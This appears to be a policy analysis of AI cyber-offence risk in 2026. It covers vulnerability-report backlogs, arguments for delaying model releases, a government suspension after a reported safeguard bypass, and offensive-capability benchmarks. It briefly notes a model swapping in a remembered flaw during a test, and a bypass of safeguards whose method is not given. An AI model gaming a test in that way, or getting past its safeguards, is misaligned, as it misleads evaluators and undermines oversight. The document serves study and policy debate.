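KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the two counts of fixes differ. VulnCheck counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, even if the maintainer never replied. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement for its products.

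The higher number is the better measure of fixes, and it is fairer to compare it with 5,087, since maintainers can't act on reports they haven't received. On that basis, they have fixed about 12%. The recent trend also looks better. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes. Two months later, the total had grown by about 200, far more than the 15 in VulnCheck's count.

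At roughly 100 fixes a month, maintainers would still need more than three years to deal with the remaining reports, assuming all of them need a fix. Open-weight models would catch up long before then.

Only 13% of the possible flaws had reached a maintainer. Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report, and that it has confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to send. To speed things up, it sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that projects can get free scans by the company's strongest models.

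Skipping the review leaves that work to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. It decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings.

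VulnCheck has also listed 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers have used only two of them. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that attackers had plenty of easier ones to choose from.

The main shortage in open-source software, then, is of people who can check reports and write fixes. Wide access would let many more users search the same projects, but much of what they found would join the same queue of reports waiting to be checked and fixed. In the simple model above, this puts w close to r, which favours restriction. Wide access would help more at companies that have their own code and enough staff to fix it but don't qualify for a restricted programme. It is unclear how many such companies there are, and the number shrinks as Anthropic and OpenAI widen trusted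 access.

Much of the work on Saxe's list, such as closing exposed administrator pages and updating old software, doesn't need looser limits either, because Anthropic already treats it as benign.

The strongest argument for loosening the defaults may be that it would lead to better vulnerability reports. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source projects. It checks each finding before contacting the maintainer and includes a reproducible demonstration in its report, and it says 80% of its 120 reports have led to fixes. Demonstrating a serious flaw can mean building at least part of an exploit, which Anthropic's defaults try to block. Organisations can apply through Red Team Access for permission to do this, but a volunteer working alone can't.

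## The case for delaying or restricting release

Other critics think strict defaults protect too little. They argue that the developer of a sufficiently capable model should hold it back until its safeguards are strong enough or someone outside the company approves the release. Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, the US government made Anthropic restrict two newer models that customers were already using.

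### Why wait

Better safeguards let fewer misuse attempts through, but at any given time there is a limit to how far a developer can lower that share. Rearranging the earlier formula for residual harm shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose R is the most harm the developer will accept, A is the number of misuse attempts, and s is the lowest share its best safeguards can achieve. The highest uplift it can safely release is then:

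**U = R / (A × s)**

In an invented example, the limit is 100 units of harm, attackers make 1,000 attempts, and the strictest safeguards the developer can build let through 1% of them. Ten attempts succeed, so each can add at most 10 units. A model that adds 30 units per successful attempt would exceed the limit. The developer would have to wait to release it until the safeguards let through only about 0.33% of attempts, or until the model offered attackers less, perhaps because defenders had fixed many of the flaws it could find.

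Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to calculate a release date, but the formula explains why someone who accepts strict defaults on today's models might want a stronger model withheld. A delay only postpones the harm unless the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards or help defenders.

Supporters of delay also worry that a release is hard to reverse. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Developers can more easily withdraw models that run on their own computers, and in June Anthropic shut off two such models within a day of being told to restrict access. After a shutdown, though, an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written, and honest customers lose a tool they may have built their work around.

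The third reason for delay is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. This works only if some defenders have the model, or one about as good, while attackers don't, so withholding a model from everyone wastes most of the head start.

### The June 2026 restrictions

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models but doesn't require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licensing system. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

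The government could have such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

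Thirty days is long enough to test a model and its safeguards but too short to fix much software, given how slowly open-source maintainers have worked through Anthropic's reports. That period also comes before trusted partners get the model, so most of the people who could write fixes would not yet have it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the order was too weak. Axios reported on 10 June 2026 that he wanted mandatory testing for several risks, including cyberattacks (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

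On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order gave no specific details of the national security concern.

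The government was acting on the Amazon report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, whose results Anthropic later reproduced with weaker models.

Anthropic wanted its models back, so its word alone would be weak evidence. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

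On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Earlier that day, OpenAI had announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers the administration approved. It didn't name the roughly 20 customers. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

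The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported bypass. Anthropic says CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for more than two weeks.

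### Judging a bypass

People can judge the danger of a safeguard bypass by what the model can do without safeguards or by what the bypass let someone do. In June, these two assessments differed sharply for Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was then the best available at finding and exploiting flaws. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

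The letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how officials reasoned, but Mythos's peak capability had clearly alarmed Washington. O'Brien quotes David Sacks, co-lead of Trump's council of technology advisers, as saying that Amodei came in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

Peak capability is a reasonable guide in the first hours after a report, when nobody knows how much else the technique can unlock. Let q be the chance that a bypass gives attackers a large part of the model's full ability, H the expected harm per day if it does, and C the cost per day of taking the model offline. Suspending the model makes sense while:

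**q × H > C**

Suppose, again with invented figures, that H is 100 and C is 5. If q is 20%, the expected harm is 20 per day, which is more than C, so the developer should suspend the model. Testers then find that much weaker models can do everything the bypass allowed, and q falls to 1%. The expected harm is now 1 per day, which is less than C, so the model should go back online. A model with a higher peak capability has a higher H, which justifies acting on weaker evidence at the start, but the developer should still reconsider when better evidence arrives.

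On this reasoning, officials could justify a brief suspension of Fable 5 but not a long one, unless they had unpublished evidence. Testing the same requests on other models shouldn't take weeks. Officials could reply that one bypass makes others more likely and they needed time to look for them. That is fair, though Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

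The restrictions also didn't fit the problem well. A safeguard that fails for foreign users also fails for Americans, yet the letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using the model.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, which made misuse less likely, even though each case could have done more damage.

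The new classifier is harder to justify. Anthropic accepted more false alarms for programmers in order to block work it had just described as routine and defensive. That may have been a sensible concession to get the model back, but it probably did little for security.

### Delays that developers chose

Developers have also held models back without a government order. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, before it had decided whether the model was Critical. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back.

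Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

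Anthropic put the argument for delay into practice when it decided that the classifiers it had accepted for its existing models were not good enough for stronger ones and should be improved before release. The decision is also some evidence that developers will not always declare their safeguards ready just because a product is. Outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic used, and how far the classifiers fell short of it, to judge whether the pause was necessary or long enough.

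This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic made the decision mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it in January. Several news reports confused the two pauses, including Johnson's article and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which both presented the six-week delay as a delay to a release.

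The training delay still matters for cyber misuse, because a thief who stole the parameters could run the model without safeguards, and better classifiers would not prevent that. Anthropic is also using the time to reassign staff. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

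Amodei wants the law to require some of this. Johnson reports that Amodei discussed two ways to slow AI down: limiting the computing power available for AI research or blocking the training and release of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. A company waiting for approval could release its product sooner by making its classifiers more accurate, which would not help it under a fixed limit on computing.

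OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

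Amodei and OpenAI both make progress depend on safeguards, so a developer with good ones could move faster. But OpenAI is mainly concerned with people losing control of AI, and its proposal would need a lot of work before it could govern cyber misuse. Perplexity is a single score for general ability, but a model's cyber skills can be uneven. Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. A threshold based on one general score could restrict a model that is poor at writing exploits, or miss one that is unusually good at it.

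Constantin also points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

### What defenders lose

Delay keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. Between 12 and 26 June, organisations that maintained critical software could not use Mythos 5 at all, while attackers could still use other companies' models. Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis.

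Anthropic's other models stayed online, so defenders lost only the advantage Mythos 5 had over their next best tool. For many routine tasks, that advantage was probably small. It would have mattered most to a team looking for flaws that only the strongest model could find, which is the work Glasswing was meant to support.

The usual reply is that a developer can delay general release while giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This answers much of the objection, but someone has to choose the defenders, and the approach works only while attackers have nothing similar. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a delay of a few weeks can preserve most of the defenders' advantage, but a delay of a year would outlast it.

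### Who decides

Government approval creates a risk of favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law or process behind it. The timing supports her complaint, because officials were approving OpenAI's customers in June, more than a month before the deadline for designing the voluntary system. They had also just used export controls against another developer, so OpenAI may have felt pressured to agree to a government request.

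OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process so that defenders know what access they can expect. Clear rules would still leave officials discretion, but could require written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had when it received the letter.

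Existing laws mostly require developers to plan for serious misuse and report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Attacks on small firms by a gang directing a model would fall well outside that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

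The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties lists cyber offence among the risks. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

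Amodei thinks any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but is sceptical of relying on Anthropic's example. Anthropic hopes a leading company with high standards will lead its rivals to raise theirs. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that its standards are still far too low.

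### Delaying alone

A company that delays alone may let a less careful one overtake it. In a February 2026 policy reported by Futurism, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This is a more serious problem for a long halt to training than for a short delay to a release. If the company with the strongest model withholds it, attackers have to use the next best one until a rival catches up. The delay protects people until then but does little afterwards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Delays of weeks can therefore make sense for one company acting alone, but longer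 ones would need its rivals to join in.

The commercial cost may also be lower than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

In an earlier post on AI policy, OpenAI proposed addressing the problem through common standards on when development should slow or stop. The Internet Governance Project (2026), responding to an earlier call from Anthropic for the option of a pause, argued that the main obstacle to such an agreement is getting rivals to commit to it, rather than working out how to verify it. It said this would be especially hard for rival countries, which would have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage.

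According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to concerns about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold back Chinese developers and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports delays shorter than the lead. But a delay protects much less against cyber misuse if a Chinese developer then releases an equally capable open-weight model, since criminals anywhere could download it and remove its safeguards.

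## How much offensive work stronger models can do

The cases for strict defaults and for delayed release both depend on offensive skill rising steeply from one strong model to the next. Testers check this with short security tasks, simulated attacks on whole networks, and attempts to exploit real software. They usually turn off the model's safeguards first, so the scores measure what someone could do after getting past all of them, which is much more than an ordinary user could do.

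### Short tasks

The UK institute AISI tests models on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to find and use a weakness in a small test system, then retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

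Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the expert-level scores from AISI's next round of tests:

| Model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview scored more than four points lower here than in AISI's April report. That difference is bigger than GPT-5.5's lead over it, so the order of the top two means little. Both scored 16 to 23 points above the other two models, which is better evidence of a real gap.

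A pass rate can't go above 100%, so it measures progress poorly once models get most tasks right. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a time horizon of 16 minutes.

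If time horizons grow exponentially, then:

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)**

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated that d was 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its starting length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

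Progress in the spring outpaced even the faster trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. In May, AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

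The 23-month figure is only a rough guide, since it starts from a single model that may not have been the best at cyber tasks. AISI also has only six tasks at the long end, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, and it estimated many of the expert times instead of measuring them.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes recent progress look slower than it was.

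### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tests longer attacks on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges, where the model has to reach a goal such as stealing particular data. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in the first three ranges below.

| Range | Difficulty | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version of it 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10; Opus 5 8 of 10 |
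| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10; Opus 5 none |
| Doing Life | Similar to The Last Ones, with antivirus software and other basic defences | None by any model, as of July 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

Early reports emphasized small differences between models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two successes on The Last Ones with Mythos Preview's three, and AISI later reported three for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with such close scores, because three successes in ten are consistent with any true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

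A model's offensive skill can rise between versions that share a name. The newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as the earlier version and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. A developer that bases its safeguards on tests of an early version could therefore underestimate the model it releases.

Newer models aren't better at everything. On average, Opus 5 completed more steps of Cooling Tower than Mythos 5, but fewer than Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three. In the Opus 5 system card, AISI draws no strong conclusion from this about attacks on industrial equipment. That is sensible, because a model can fail Cooling Tower without reaching the industrial part, as the first version of Mythos Preview did when it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers.

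The clearest jump was on Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

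GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed about ten weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, failed every attempt to complete AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro also failed to complete it. But these failures don't settle whether OpenAI is ahead of every rival, because Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model and AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave Astra a head start, which makes its result somewhat less impressive. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

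None of these ranges has a security team trying to stop the attack. In AISI's earlier ranges, a model could set off alarms without any penalty, whereas in a real company an alarm might lead someone to disconnect the machine. Getting better at avoiding detection would help models with this, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found almost no improvement. Astra succeeded at 52% of attempts on the evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence about companies whose networks nobody monitors at night, but weaker evidence about companies with a good security team.

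The tests allow large token budgets, but these can be within a small-time criminal's means. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, Thesis9 reports. AISI found that models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit on its earlier ranges, so a better-funded attacker might get further than the tests show.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

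Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on finding and exploiting flaws, with all safeguards turned off. In its OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets no hints about where a flaw might be. In its Firefox test, the model gets known crashes from an older version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. ExploitBench similarly uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and gives the model five attempts at each. The multi-stage operations in CyScenarioBench include simulated employees and monitoring that reacts to the attacker.

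| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

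On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 turned about 13% of its partial successes into complete exploits, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5. The three models differ mostly in this last step.

Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 varies by test. Mythos 5 produced about three times as many complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, but only a third more on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz ratio comes from 17 exploits, so it could easily have been quite different. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's protections, including its process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over part of the browser. Success on that test falls far short of breaking into an up-to-date browser.

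Tests of how well models find software flaws have become less useful because the best models do so well on them. Anthropic dropped one such test, CyberGym, because the top scores were at or near the maximum. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores for two OpenAI models that differ much less on CyberGym than on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym and 25.95% on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and 39.5%.

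Grading errors can also stop scores from rising. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another test of finding flaws, couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right part of the code. This artificially limited scores, so OpenAI improved the grading.

### Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model before GPT-6 Astra. The results below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, the system card and Irregular, except for three scores that OpenAI showed mainly in charts, which come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

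| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 compiled programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
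| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Break real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete ten multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |

Astra, the stronger model, did better on every test, and its biggest advantage was again in exploitation. It was only slightly better at finding flaws on SEC-bench Pro but more than three times as successful at exploiting new ones.

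#### Contamination

The perfect score on ExploitBench needs the most caution because a model that saw a flaw and its exploit during training may be remembering the answer, which researchers call contamination. In one case that OpenAI caught, Astra failed to exploit a flaw in the test, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that one instead.

To avoid this, OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze describes Astra's score as dropping from 100% to 39%, but contamination may explain only part of the drop because the two tests are scored differently. The original test gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and partial credit for getting part of the way. For the rebuilt test, OpenAI reports the rate of complete exploits. If Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts on every flaw, its chance of at least one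 success in five would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but the scoring clearly affects the comparison.

The 39% isn't exact either. When OpenAI later compared Astra with GPT-6 Sol, it reported that Astra scored 31.5% on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in the same engine. Astra had a large lead in both comparisons.

Astra also had a large lead on SRE-Bench, whose programs the testers developed privately so that no model could have seen them. When OpenAI gave the models four attempts at each program, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens. Contamination therefore inflates some of Astra's scores but doesn't explain its improvement.

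The same problem could distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models, such as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also uses ExploitBench.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. Mythos 5 got 78% of the available credit on ExploitBench in Anthropic's test and GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.5% in OpenAI's, but Anthropic scored three attempts per flaw and OpenAI scored five. On ExploitGym, Anthropic limits the time a model can take, while OpenAI limits the number of tokens it can use.

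#### Real targets

FrontierCyber is closer to what an attacker does. Irregular uses current software and hardware, plants no flaws, and gives the model a goal without telling it how to get there. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

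The difficulty labels don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the three lower levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the Elite level may not be a clear limit on what Astra can do. There are also only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a target with all its usual protections in place. In one case, Astra exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

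OpenAI's experts saw Astra succeed against well-protected targets. They gave it the source code of a browser and an operating system, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or direct the research.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit. It broke into the public version after another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. That exploit gave extra privileges to someone who could already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way in.

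These tests are stronger evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra than any benchmark score, because the targets were real and widely used. But two successes are too few to estimate how often Astra would succeed against other targets. OpenAI also doesn't report running the same tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from them how much Astra improved on it. Astra may have done better here than in Irregular's tests because it had the source code, many subagents and more time. If so, an attacker's results will depend a lot on how much computing power they have and whether they have the code.

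Attacks are getting cheaper as well. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If Astra cost three times as much per token, an attacker would save nothing on each success, but could still do things that GPT-5.6 Sol can't.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Measured offensive skill can rise gradually or suddenly, depending on what the tester counts. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, a substantial but fairly ordinary improvement. But no earlier model had finished the attack, and Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. This fits the earlier calculation for a 32-step attack.

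The Firefox results show the same pattern. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of trials with at least partial progress rose from 69% to 87%, while the share with a complete exploit rose from 9% to 52%. An attacker who needed a working exploit would have found Opus 5 about six times as useful, a jump that someone measuring only partial progress would have missed.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the trend on AISI's separate short tasks, where a model can score without completing a whole network attack, so counting whole attacks doesn't account for every jump. AISI describes the two models' gains on long attacks as some of the largest it has seen. The best reading of the evidence is that skill at individual tasks has risen quickly, with at least one real acceleration in spring 2026, and that the ability to complete whole attacks has risen in bigger and less predictable steps.

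Setting a new model's safeguards by extrapolating from the last one is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but OpenAI's next top model solved it every time. A developer can get some warning by also measuring how far failed attempts got, since a model that often stops just before the end may need only a small improvement to finish.

### Whether general capability predicts offensive skill

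Over periods of a year or more, a model's general capability is a good guide to its offensive cyber skill. AISI found that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it estimated for ordinary software tasks using data from the research non-profit METR. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks offensive skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. Opus 5 fits that view, because it far outperformed Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks even though Anthropic did not deliberately train it for them.

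General capability is a much worse guide to offensive skill when comparing two models from about the same time. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. The difference is not statistically significant, but Mythos 5 completed far more exploits on the Firefox test. A developer that set cyber limits by general capability would have treated the two models as equally dangerous.

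The tie matches AISI's view that the two models are similarly capable of attacking small company networks. But Mythos 5 did clearly better on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks. This disagreement is hard to explain, but one possible reason is that CyScenarioBench includes defences that respond to the attacker, while AISI's ranges don't.

Specialised training can also raise a model's offensive skill separately from its general skill. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of GPT-5.5, and it scored about 50% higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Some of that difference may arise because OpenAI's Cyber models are meant to refuse fewer security requests. The rest would be extra offensive skill, which a developer could detect only by testing for it directly.

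## How much attackers have gained in practice

Researchers can directly measure how much a model helps attackers by asking people to attack practice systems with and without it. You can't tell this from high test scores alone. Researchers can also study real intrusions, but then they have to guess what the attackers would have managed without AI.

### Experiments with people

Few controlled experiments exist. AISI commissioned the largest, a randomised trial run by the research organisation RAND and described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of penetration testing. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is a study of reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does.

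| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Half had 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, half had no AI | Mostly no statistically significant uplift on three complete attacks |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in 20 pairs, matched by experience | One of each pair had an AI agent, the other had no AI | Average score of 66 with AI and 27 without |
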